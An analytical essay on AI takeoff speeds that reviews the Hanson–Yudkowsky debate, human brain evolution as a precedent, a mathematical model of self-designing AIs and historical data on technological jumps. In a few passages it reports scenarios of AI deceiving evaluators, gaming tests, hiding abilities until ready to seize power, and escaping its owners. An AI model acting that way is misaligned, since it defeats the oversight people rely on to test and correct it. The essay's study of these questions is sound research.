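The growth record alone doesn't suggest that AI will cause the next acceleration in growth. Hanson expects AI to be the cause because of how much of the economy it could affect. An innovation confined to one small sector can't speed up the rest very much, and even extraordinary progress in manufacturing would affect less than a tenth of the American economy. But wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace most human labour would affect nearly everything. Factories could produce such machines far faster than people can raise and educate children, and the cost of the machines would fall as quickly as the cost of computing.

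In this account the machines don't have to become cleverer than people, because billions of cheap workers of ordinary ability would be enough. Hanson thought the most likely kind was a whole brain emulation, a computer model made by scanning a particular person's brain in enough detail that the model behaves as the original would. This differs from Good's idea of machines that design ever-better machines, although the emulations would speed up computer research too.

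Hanson also drew qualitative lessons from the past transitions, and these matter more to his disagreement with Yudkowsky. In *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), he writes that such transitions are very rare, that the gains have spread more and more equally over the last three (the arrival of humans, farming and industry), and that all three seem to have come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations.

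Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) concludes from past transitions that the next one should bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". Humans displaced their rivals almost completely, but farmers and hunters coexisted for millennia. By the industrial revolution, ideas travelled so easily that Britain, which started it, gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, though Western Europe as a whole gained much more relative to outsiders.

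Three cases are weak evidence of a trend, because three events would fall in order of increasing equality one time in six by chance. The mechanism strengthens the argument. If knowledge leaks to competitors more easily than it used to, whoever makes the first breakthrough will find it harder to keep the advantage.

In "Setting the Stage", a post from his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson gave a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly, without warning, go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to put the chance at over 10 percent. Neither of them calculated a probability.

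### Whether AI belongs with farming and industry

Yudkowsky argued that nobody should extend these growth rates to self-improving AI, though he didn't dispute the rates themselves. In "The Weak Inside View", another post from his debate with Hanson, he sorted forecasting problems by what the forecaster knows. Engineers can calculate an outcome no one has seen if every part behaves in a precisely known way, as with the first moon rocket. The outside view, which bases a forecast on how similar cases turned out, works better when there are many such cases.

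But Yudkowsky thought that both methods fail when a case is new because its underlying causes have changed. There is then no precise theory, and people end up arguing about which past cases are similar. He recommended what he called the weak inside view, which means picturing the causes and drawing only loose, non-numerical conclusions, and only where the evidence strongly favors one side.

In 2008, for example, he wouldn't have bet against anyone who extended Moore's law to 2015, because the same kind of people would still be designing the chips. He didn't trust it past the arrival of superintelligence, when the designers would change. He was sure that progress would speed up if minds running a million times faster took over, and said he would be "downright indignant" if it didn't, but he wouldn't predict how large the speedup would be.

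Hanson rejected the contrast between deep causes and surface resemblance. He argued in "Abstraction, Not Analogy" that every way of thinking about something leaves out details, and that it should be judged only by whether it leaves out the right ones for the purpose. For example, someone who wants to know how hard a hammer is to carry should consider its weight and can ignore its colour, while someone hanging it on a wall as decoration should do the opposite. Economists have spent decades finding out which features matter for growth, and Hanson claimed that machine minds resemble the earlier transitions in those features.

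In his reply, *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Yudkowsky asked how anyone decides which things to group together. One person might predict that Socrates will die from drinking hemlock because other people who drank it died. Another might know how the poison disrupts the junction between nerves and muscles, and predict his death without having seen a case. Yudkowsky thought that Hanson was reasoning like the first person, but without any past cases of self-improving AI to reason from. He wrote that to use one word, "singularity", for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

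This is a serious problem for Hanson because he chose his cases by their outcome. He included farming and industry because growth sped up, and left out fire, writing and computers because it didn't. Such a list can suggest how large another speed-up would be, but it can't show that AI will produce one. Hanson's case for that depends on his argument about wages and labour, which is the kind of causal reasoning Yudkowsky recommended.

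The selection supports Hanson on a different question, which is how likely a new factor is to speed up growth. In *Foom Debate, Again* he observes that dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but overall growth has suddenly and lastingly increased only three times. An AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be one more new factor. Since most new factors caused no such increase, anyone who expects this one to transform the world within days needs a specific reason. This is Hanson's best argument, and it doesn't depend on AI being similar to earlier innovations such as the plough.

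Yudkowsky has an equally good argument. Human brains have hardly changed since farming began, so we can't infer from the growth that farming and industry brought what happens when the researchers themselves improve. Brains did get larger during the hunting era, but through natural selection, not because people redesigned their own minds. Yudkowsky had expressed the feedback from such self-improvement as dy/dt = f(y), but his argument doesn't depend on that equation. Hanson can answer that each earlier transition also changed what drove growth, and that growth still sped up by a similar factor each time. That answer is somewhat persuasive, but it relies on the same two or three ratios.

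### Which ideas have earned trust

Hanson's distrust of Yudkowsky's reasoning came from a more general concern that new theories are easy to invent and usually wrong. In "Test Near, Apply Far" he imagined someone who proposes a new kind of matter to explain the vast empty regions of the distant universe. Before believing the proposal, one should ask where nearby this matter ought to turn up, and look for it there. Similarly, he wanted the inventor of ideas like "optimization power" and "recursion" to show first that they explain something familiar. In his view, ideas from growth economics had passed that test because thousands of researchers had checked them against data.

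Yudkowsky asked which ideas, tested before humans existed, could have predicted the effects of human intelligence. Hanson admitted that observers at the time might not have had enough evidence "to do a decent job". His rule can therefore fail on the kind of event that matters here, but untested theories might not have done any better. An observer who had watched apes for a million years could have thought of many plausible stories about what bigger brains would do, but would have had no way to tell which was right.

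Hanson and Yudkowsky's most concrete exchange on this was about labour. Simple growth models combine how many people work, how long and how fast into one quantity. Yudkowsky objected that a hundred times as many researchers are not equivalent to the same researchers thinking a hundred times faster. Scientists often have to wait for one result before they can start on the next, so adding more of them may not speed up the work in proportion. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers separately. Economists had never needed to test this difference, because everyone they studied thought at about the same speed. A growth model can therefore be checked for years without being tested on thinking speed, which AI would change.

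Hanson maintains his general complaint in a later blog post, *Vet Abstractions*, where he calls the use of unchecked abstractions his main criticism of discussions about AI risk. He suggests testing an abstraction against examples it should cover, and comparing what related abstractions imply about the same case.

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky criticized such arguments as "reference class tennis". One person groups AI with the farming and industrial revolutions, and another groups it with failed prophecies of a new world. Whatever happens, someone can say afterwards that it resembled their class. Yudkowsky himself would have chosen the origin of life and the arrival of human designers, from which he would conclude that forecasts of business as usual end up looking foolish.

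He contrasted this with predicting when a student will hand in an essay, where a forecaster has hundreds of similar cases and can safely ignore the student's reasons why this time will be different. Hanson had a handful of transitions, no two very similar. He had no record of how well people forecast transitions from such a list, and the experiments that support the outside view did not test anything similar.

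Hanson protested in the comments that he had never asked anyone to stop arguing, and had spent more time on Yudkowsky's case than most people had. He had a point, since he had already written in *Parsing The Parable* (2008) that inside and outside views are both valuable, usually about equally. He added that uncertainty is no reason to prefer the inside view, because people who reason about causes must also choose which few to include, and their choices will differ more when they know less.

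### A shared explosion or a single winner

The two forecasts are closer than the argument over method makes them sound. Both men expected machine intelligence to bring a more drastic change than the industrial revolution did. Hanson wrote in his magazine article that if the next transition were as gradual as that one, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. Most economists would find this about as hard to believe as an AI taking over in a weekend.

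Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much warning there would be, but mainly about whether the growth would happen across the whole economy or inside one machine. Yudkowsky expected one machine because AI programs couldn't share what they learned. In 2008, programmers writing a new system could get raw data for it, but they hardly ever reused what another system had learned, because every design stored it differently. Yudkowsky therefore expected an AI's improvements to itself to stay within that AI.

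Developers now routinely download and adapt models that others have trained, and a few basic designs have spread across the industry. This fits Hanson's picture of leaking knowledge better than Yudkowsky's picture of isolated projects. But the leading companies keep the internals of their strongest models secret, and if the takeoff were very fast, they would need to keep those secrets only briefly to stay ahead.

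Hanson's predictions about dates have held up less well. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He compared the AI boom of that time to earlier ones, when impressive demonstrations had also convinced people that human-level AI was near. He also argued that innovation mostly consists of many small steps, so AI was unlikely to arrive without much warning. By 2026, METR was attributing most of a recent speed-up in progress at Anthropic to help from AI, and Hanson's estimate of at least a century looks far too long.

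That estimate was also an outside view, based on how much progress AI researchers reported in their own specialties. His growth modes had suggested that a transition was overdue or would come later this century. So the same careful forecaster got very different dates from two sets of past cases.

The blog post *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes at length a restatement of Hanson's position that is more moderate than the paper. Hanson writes that some time in the next few centuries the economy will probably enter a transition of roughly a decade, after which it may double "every few months or faster". He considers AI the most likely cause and says another speed-up might follow within a year or two. He thinks a decade is long enough for ordinary testing to show whether AI systems do what their owners want.

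The post's author replies with a thought experiment in which someone asks whether a single enormous nuclear bomb, dropped on New York, would wipe out humanity. Past economic transitions took far longer than an explosion, but nobody would treat this as evidence about the bomb. People know the trend is irrelevant only because they already understand what bombs do, and the author thinks they likewise need to understand AI before they can judge whether the trend applies to it.

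Hanson replied in the comments that his critic had offered no other basis for estimating the speed of change. He also objected to using superintelligence to explain how an AI would escape, because the AI would first have to grow a great deal, and its owners could notice the growth and stop it. Another commenter doubted that they would, because developers had no good measure of which abilities were dangerous, and their training systems would not automatically halt a run when a model crossed a threshold.

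## The evolution of the human brain as a precedent

Yudkowsky rejected farming and industry as precedents for AI because human brains hardly changed while growth sped up. He preferred the evolution of the human brain, an earlier event in which minds themselves improved. According to *Primate Memory* (Matsuzawa 2021), the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived five to seven million years ago. Animal brains had been evolving for about 500 million years by then. Human and chimpanzee DNA differs by 1.2 percent, but humans have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees' tools include stones for cracking nuts. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and about three times the size expected for a primate of our body size.

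If each improvement to a brain had been much harder than the one before, evolution should have slowed as brains got better. Yudkowsky sees no such slowdown. He puts about 3.2 million years between the apelike Australopithecus and Homo erectus, and only 1.8 million between Homo erectus and us. He admits that three fossils can be chosen to suit an argument, so he also cites the record of tools, campfires and brain sizes, which he reads as steady or slightly accelerating progress. He infers that better brain designs did not meet steeply diminishing returns. His 2008 argument that a self-improving AI would stall or explode depends on this reading of human evolution.

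In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander applies the comparison to the history of AI. If the years since 1955 correspond to 500 million years of evolution, then the seven million years it took to get from a chimpanzee's level to ours correspond to about one year of AI progress. He rightly calls this comparison forced, because nothing connects the two timescales.

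The inference from human evolution applies to AI only if four conditions hold. Minds must be at least as easy for engineers to improve as they were for natural selection. Making an AI bigger must have drawbacks for its developers similar to those a bigger brain has for an animal. Developers must be selecting for something that can jump the way human achievement did. And the jump in human achievement must have come from better brains rather than from culture, unless AI has an equivalent of culture.

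### What a growing brain is evidence of

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* looks at how an animal uses its energy rather than treating brain size as a measure of intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how their brains work. If quadrupling an ape's brain had been enough to produce human intelligence, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner, since strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly.

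The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. When a species is roughly in equilibrium, an extra unit of energy should yield the same reproductive benefit in the brain as in the immune system, because otherwise selection would shift energy from one to the other. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking on 19 percent. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain would shrink, just as someone whose room is already bright enough spends less on lighting after buying more efficient bulbs. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better brain designs must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it in total.

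The argument supports only a limited conclusion. Selection favors a larger brain only if the extra tissue improves thinking and better thinking leads to more surviving offspring. The fact that brains grew shows that these two effects together outweighed the extra energy use, but not how large each effect was. A much bigger brain might have improved thinking only slightly and still been favored, if being slightly cleverer than one's rivals won mates. Yudkowsky concedes that sexual selection could have inflated the value of intelligence in this way, and that an AI trying to solve a scientific problem would not get a similar benefit from a small advantage.

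Yudkowsky also concedes that the evidence supports almost no numerical estimates. It rules out the claim that steady gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware, since our ancestors' brains grew fourfold rather than a hundredfold. But it provides little information about brains larger than ours. Neanderthals may have had larger brains, which suggests to him that selection for brain size has been weak in recent evolution.

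The constraints on brain size don't apply well to AI. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, while an AI developer can make a system far larger by buying more chips and electricity. GPT-3, a language model from the company OpenAI, had about a hundred times as many adjustable parameters as its predecessor. Growth in computing power does support the same limited inference as growth in brain size. When developers buy more computing power as their methods improve, that is good evidence that the extra power is worth its price, but it doesn't measure how much cleverer their systems become.

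### Whether engineers face the same difficulties

A steady pace of improvement is weaker evidence against diminishing returns if selection for intelligence was intensifying. It probably was, because the more our ancestors did with their brains, the more their competition with each other would have depended on brains. Stronger selection could then have kept the pace steady even if the same amount of selection was producing less improvement.

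Yudkowsky answers with a standard result from population genetics. A new mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole species, and the spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. With an advantage of 3 percent and 500,000 individuals, the chance is 6 percent and the spread takes 875 generations. If the advantage is a hundred times smaller, the chance falls to 0.06 percent and the spread takes 87,500 generations, or around two million years. Brain evolution would therefore have nearly stopped if each improvement had become a hundred times less valuable. This result constrains the reproductive value of an improvement, but again it constrains the gain in thinking only indirectly.

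His other evidence is that one species dominates. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has a monopoly on poison. He would expect the same of intelligence if the leaders faced steeply diminishing returns and other species could catch up. But our ancestors had close competitors until recently, including the Neanderthals.

One objection to this precedent is that human intelligence may have been a freak success that looks easy only because nobody exists to observe the planets where it failed. Yudkowsky takes this seriously and compares it to lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which would normally take more than five hours. Nearly all of them fail. The few who succeed will have spent, on average, about the same time on each lock, even if one was ten times harder than another. By this reasoning, the improbable steps in our evolution should be spread widely across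 Earth's history. The few million years between apes and humans are probably too short to be one of those steps, so the objection is stronger against earlier stages of evolution than against the one in dispute.

It remains unclear whether a step that was easy for evolution is also easy for engineers. Yudkowsky argues that it should be, because natural selection can't plan. Every intermediate form has to be useful in itself, which is why evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel. Engineers can imagine the finished wheel and work towards it, so he expects every stage to be easier for them than it was for evolution.

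Even so, the relative difficulty of the stages might be different for engineers than it was for evolution. Engineers might take eighty years to match Homo erectus and another ninety to match us, although evolution took far longer on the first step than the second. Yudkowsky would be "astonished" by this, because humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain architecture, so anyone who could build a chimpanzee brain should be close to building a human one.

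That reply assumes that AI development will pass through a stage similar to an ape's brain. But in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of a debate with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky himself says that GPT-3 was better than a chimpanzee at a wide range of text tasks, yet neither as smart nor as deeply general. If AI acquires abilities in such a different order, the speed of evolution's last step is a poor guide to how long AI's last step will take.

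### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano had criticised the comparison on different grounds in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*, which Ngo (2020) quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He argued that natural selection favoured chimpanzees for surviving as chimpanzees, which overlaps only slightly with doing science or building technology. A few simple changes might therefore have made them far better at technology, but those changes went unused until our ancestors reached circumstances in which they were useful. Alexander compares this to a company with brilliant products and no sales department. When it hires salespeople, its sales rise sharply, but only because it had neglected something obvious for years.

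AI developers want useful systems all along, so Christiano expects them to adopt such changes as soon as they become available, leaving no backlog to release at once. (He has a separate case for continuous progress, based on other technologies.)

Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are useless for technology because their intelligence isn't general. Building a nuclear reactor takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and more, and no animal evolved to do any of these. Yet brains that evolved for chipping flint and outwitting other people proved good enough for all of them. Since few genes separate us from chimpanzees, he argued, some small change to a mind's design must be able to make it capable in many fields at once, regardless of which abilities selection favored. He granted Christiano that progress should "look at least somewhat different" when developers aim for generality directly.

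Ngo, an AI researcher, tried to find out where the two positions part. He asked why other animals lack anything close to human culture, and considered three explanations:

- Culture isn't much use to an animal until its other abilities are nearly human (40 percent).
- Culture would be useful, but natural selection doesn't directly favour it (45 percent).
- The skills behind culture are too complex for such animals to acquire (15 percent).

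The percentages are his rough estimates of how likely each one is to be the main explanation. Only the second fits Christiano's argument well. Ngo supports the first by citing work on how accurately animals copy each other. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for about ten copies on average, and at 95 percent it lasts for about twenty. So a small gain in ability can make culture much more valuable. If that caused the human jump, a breeder who had selected for culture from the start would have seen a jump too.

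Ngo also doubted that AI developers would avoid oversights like evolution's. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after an influential book, *Perceptrons*, criticised them. One commenter objected that Christiano's argument doesn't require developers to be clever, as long as they keep judging AI systems by how useful they are. Ngo replied with a thought experiment about breeding monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano's view implies that the monkeys' progress would be much smoother than ours was. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting it to be about as abrupt.

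Nobody can run that experiment, and AI development is the nearest substitute. Developers have selected for usefulness, and widely useful systems arrived well before any that could match people at everything. That favours Christiano's view so far, though a jump could still come later. After following the exchange, Alexander concluded that the chimpanzee comparison shouldn't count for much.

### How much of the gap is culture

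Some of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from language, writing and the number of people, so better brains can't account for all of it. A person raised alone in a forest would not invent electricity. Stout and Hecht (2017) describe one family of theories in which people accumulate complex culture mainly because individuals became more intelligent. In other theories, the way people learn from each other plays a larger role.

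Yudkowsky saw that this could undermine his argument. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that a species crosses once, the enormous gains from crossing it won't recur when minds improve further. He replied that culture depends on good brains, since chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also argued that humans may have barely crossed the threshold, because speech is slow and every child starts from nothing, whereas an AI could copy a complete skill into another AI. But he acknowledged that going from no accumulation to a little might matter more than going from a little to a lot, and he didn't claim to have settled the question.

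Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the sudden growth in human achievement almost entirely to culture. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden, general leap in an AI's capabilities.) When an animal dies, what it learned during its life is lost, and only a slight change in the species' genes remains. Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. If culture preserves even one part in ten thousand of that learning, it advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. In this account, individual brains improved smoothly, and achievement grew explosively once people found a way to pass on what they learned.

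Pope argues that AI training has no waste on that scale to recover. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result and then adjusting the design slightly. Each new model starts from scratch, but it uses several times the computing power of the last one, so recovering the earlier work would add little.

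Pope's figure of 100,000 depends on equating one update in a brain with one generation of natural selection, which is little more than a guess. His account also overstates the break between animals and humans. Many animals pass on traditions, as Stout and Hecht note, although researchers dispute whether any of those traditions build on one another. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, suggests that our ancestors were already teaching each other as much as was worthwhile before some other change made learning more valuable. If that change was a better brain, Yudkowsky's reading becomes somewhat more plausible.

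AI may also have a smaller version of the bottleneck. A language model can learn things during a conversation and lose them when the conversation ends, unless someone saves them. How much a system would gain by keeping everything it learned this way is an open question.

Pope thinks takeoff could still be fast if AI systems take over AI research, or if they gather their own training data much faster than human scientists can. He expects either to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, but he bases this on how AI development works. If he is right about culture, the human precedent is not evidence for or against a fast takeoff.

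### Evolution with designed offspring

In these arguments, each side can choose which features of evolution matter. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, does something more exact. He keeps the equation that biologists use for a population and changes the way offspring arise:

y_m(t+1) = Σ_n Q_mn · f_n · y_n(t)

Here y_n(t) is the number of programs of type n in generation t. The fitness f_n is the number of offspring each of them has, and Q_mn is the probability that an offspring of a type n program is of type m. The sum runs over all parent types.

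Q describes mutations in biology, which are random, mostly small and roughly reversible, but in Harris's model it describes what each AI designs. The designs form an endlessly branching tree in which no program appears twice. People control f by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants receive. Fitness therefore means resources, and an AI can have high fitness without being intelligent.

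According to a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, average fitness never falls if there is no mutation. It rises each generation by the variance of fitness divided by the average. For example, if half of a population has one offspring each and the other half has three, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation's average is 2.5.

Self-designing AIs have no such guarantee. Harris gives the example of a chain in which each AI designs a single successor worse than itself, so fitness falls towards zero. A program's long-run success depends on the average growth factor of all its descendants, which he calls its lineage exponent (unrelated to the exponent q), so a mediocre program that designs excellent successors will outlast an excellent one that designs poor successors.

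Harris then looks for conditions that do guarantee improvement. One is "η-locking", in which every program has at least a fixed probability, η, of producing a copy of itself that will only ever make further copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness approaches the highest value that any reachable program attains or comes arbitrarily close to. Suppose that value is 10 and η is 0.1. Programs that are still redesigning themselves lose at least a tenth of their offspring to locked copies, so their numbers can grow at most ninefold per generation. Locked copies with a fitness of 9.5 grow 9.5-fold and eventually crowd them out.

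A weaker condition requires only that each program produces an offspring as fit as itself with probability at least η. Average fitness can then fluctuate forever, and the theorem guarantees only that its long-run geometric mean is at least η times the maximum, which is 1 in this example.

Harris also considers AIs that earn resources partly by being capable and partly by deceiving the people who evaluate them. If the two contributions add together and evolve independently, both approach their maximum in the population under η-locking and limited fitness. He suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgement. AIs might still learn to game the tests, but selection would no longer favour deceiving human evaluators in particular.

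The mathematics improves on the verbal analogy because it turns "selection will make AI better" into a claim that can be false, and identifies a condition that would make it true. Developers could try to meet that condition by keeping copies of their earlier systems. But Harris has to assume the upper limit on fitness, and he has no data on Q, which describes how good AIs are at designing better AIs. Yudkowsky hoped to learn this from the fossil record. The model also leaves out communication between AIs and the merging of their code, so it can't represent anything like culture, which Pope thinks caused the human jump.

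The model also does not predict how fast a takeoff would be. Its main theorems describe what happens after unlimited time, and it measures time in generations. If a population starts with 1 percent locked copies of fitness 9.5 and 99 percent locked copies of fitness 9, the fitter copies need about 170 generations to reach 99 percent. That takes about a week if a generation lasts an hour, and about 170 years if it lasts a year.

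## Past technologies as a precedent

Christiano's main argument for gradual AI progress is based on the history of technology, not evolution. Most inventions improve in small steps, and he expects AI to do the same. Before someone builds an impressive machine, someone could usually have built a slightly worse one that was already useful. AI that can transform the world should therefore arrive after AI that can almost do so.

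*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes Christiano's prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would involve far faster growth than the world economy has ever had. He also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

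He doubts there will be a huge gap between one AI system and the next, partly because investors would have had to overlook enormous profits. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, half that sum should have bought an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and its owners would have profited enormously in the meantime. He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. Before any AI is great at improving AI, another will be mediocre at it, so the feedback should build up gradually.

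### Sharp thresholds

Yudkowsky replied that a nearly finished technology often achieves almost nothing. His standard example is again the nuclear chain reaction, which has a sharp threshold between dying out and growing without limit. He says the physicists who built the first working pile in Chicago had an almost-working one only an hour earlier. He makes the same point about Bitcoin, saying that no earlier cryptocurrency had 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

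Alexander doubts that a nuclear chain reaction is a good model for self-improving AI. A pile below the threshold dies out because neutrons get lost, but an AI keeps each improvement it makes, so even one that improves itself very slowly ends up better than it started.

Usefulness can have thresholds even if ability doesn't. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports a better test score. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Progress is equally fast in both years, but only the second would seem sudden.

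Christiano offered to predict gradual progress on any measure that Yudkowsky cared about, such as how much people pay for AI or how many jobs it does. Yudkowsky distrusts such measures. Regulators can keep a useful AI off the market for years, and an AI that planned to seize power would have reason to hide its abilities until it was ready. The economy could then look normal until the end. His view is hard to test because he and Christiano both expect steady growth for now.

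### How often technologies have jumped

The most systematic evidence comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). AI Impacts looked for inventions that might have caused sudden progress, using its researchers' own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which it offered rewards. For each invention, it chose something measurable, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day, and collected historical records, ending up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

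The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If someone now reaches 800, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so this is a jump of 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new record plainly departed from it.

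Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 had at least one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
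| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
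| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

The telegraph appears twice because the first cable worked for only about a month.

A jump in technology can equal thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate simply because that rate was slow. Over about a thousand years before nuclear weapons, explosives went from half the power of TNT to twice its power, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, or eleven more doublings. At the old pace, those would have taken more than 5,500 years.

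The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researchers extend. They normally assumed that progress was linear or exponential, which made the *Great Eastern* 400 years early. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along a steeper curve, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. This is a rare case in which real data seemed to be heading for infinity. The predicted growth didn't happen, and by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for forty years.

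*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines what caused the jumps, and some of these cases support Yudkowsky. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't hold the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, so steady progress in speed and range produced a sudden jump in crossing times. Missiles were similar, because an unpowered missile has to travel at several thousand miles an hour to cross an ocean. Grace points out that someone following the progress of rockets could have predicted that jump. Forecasters can't do the same for AI because nobody knows which level of ability matters.

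Other jumps happened because someone had an unusual goal. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten the people of Paris, and accepted poor accuracy and a small shell in return for range. The steamship *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. Jumps were most common in features that weren't a product's main purpose, such as a ship's size. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. Even nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

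This pattern fits Christiano's argument that AI developers leave no backlog of easy gains because they aim for usefulness all along. However, Grace lists as an open question whether jumps are rarer where people work harder to improve what is being measured.

Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither jumped ahead by ten years or more. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the program that made neural networks famous in 2012, was a few years ahead of the trend in labelling images, but the researchers had only two years of earlier contest results to compare it with.

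### What the base rate is worth

On average, each trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years. This suggests that a given measure of AI progress has roughly a 1 percent chance of such a jump per decade. The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to have jumped, so they regard their figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

But a rate per year may be the wrong one to use, because some of the trends cover thousands of years in which technology hardly changed, whereas AI progresses a great deal in a single year. Grace also gives a rate per unit of progress, which is much higher. About 14 percent of the progress in an average trend came from large, robust jumps. By that measure, the chance that AI crosses any particular level in such a jump is about one in seven, although the choice of trends probably inflates this figure too.

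AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers whether AI is more likely to jump than other technologies. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match or outperform people at a wide range of tasks.) The researchers found no convincing reason to put the chance above what they call an "extremely low base rate", though they consider the question open. At the time, AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. After the larger count, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought.

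An intelligence explosion doesn't require a jump, because even growth that ends in a blow-up follows a smooth curve until then. A lasting change in the speed of progress might be a better comparison. The study found that 15 of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. The brightest artificial lights improved by about half a percent a year until the 1940s, then by an average of 90 percent a year for 65 years.

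Grace made this count quickly and warns against relying on it without further checks. If it is roughly right, a forecaster shouldn't assume that AI will keep its present pace just because technologies usually do. But people found the new methods or materials behind these changes, so the changes don't show how much a technology speeds up when it does the research itself.

### How fast AI spreads and how fast it improves

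Another argument from past technologies is that people were slow to adopt them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They expect AI to keep improving, but argue that its effects will be gradual even if its abilities grow rapidly, because a technology changes the world only when people put it to use.

*AI as Normal Technology* divides this process into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives language models as an example of a method and an AI code editor as a product. Early adoption begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Each stage has its own delays, and the last can be very slow. Air traffic controllers still use mid-twentieth-century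 technology, even though its drawbacks are obvious.

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread. They reject the comparison between AGI and nuclear weapons. The builders of a bomb know at once whether it works, and its effects are immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither to be true of AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that self-improvement would change this. AI research depends on expensive computing and real-world data, and researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. Even if AI overcame these limits on research, the obstacles outside the laboratory would remain. They concede that they could be wrong about the limits on research, and they call for early-warning systems to detect self-improvement.

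The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, responded in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its members expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and to emerge so capable that estimates based on today's AI no longer apply. The loop would run inside AI companies, which face little regulation, know how to use AI and quickly adopt their own latest models. The group agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI's role in research will increase gradually, but notes that a smooth increase can still be extremely steep.

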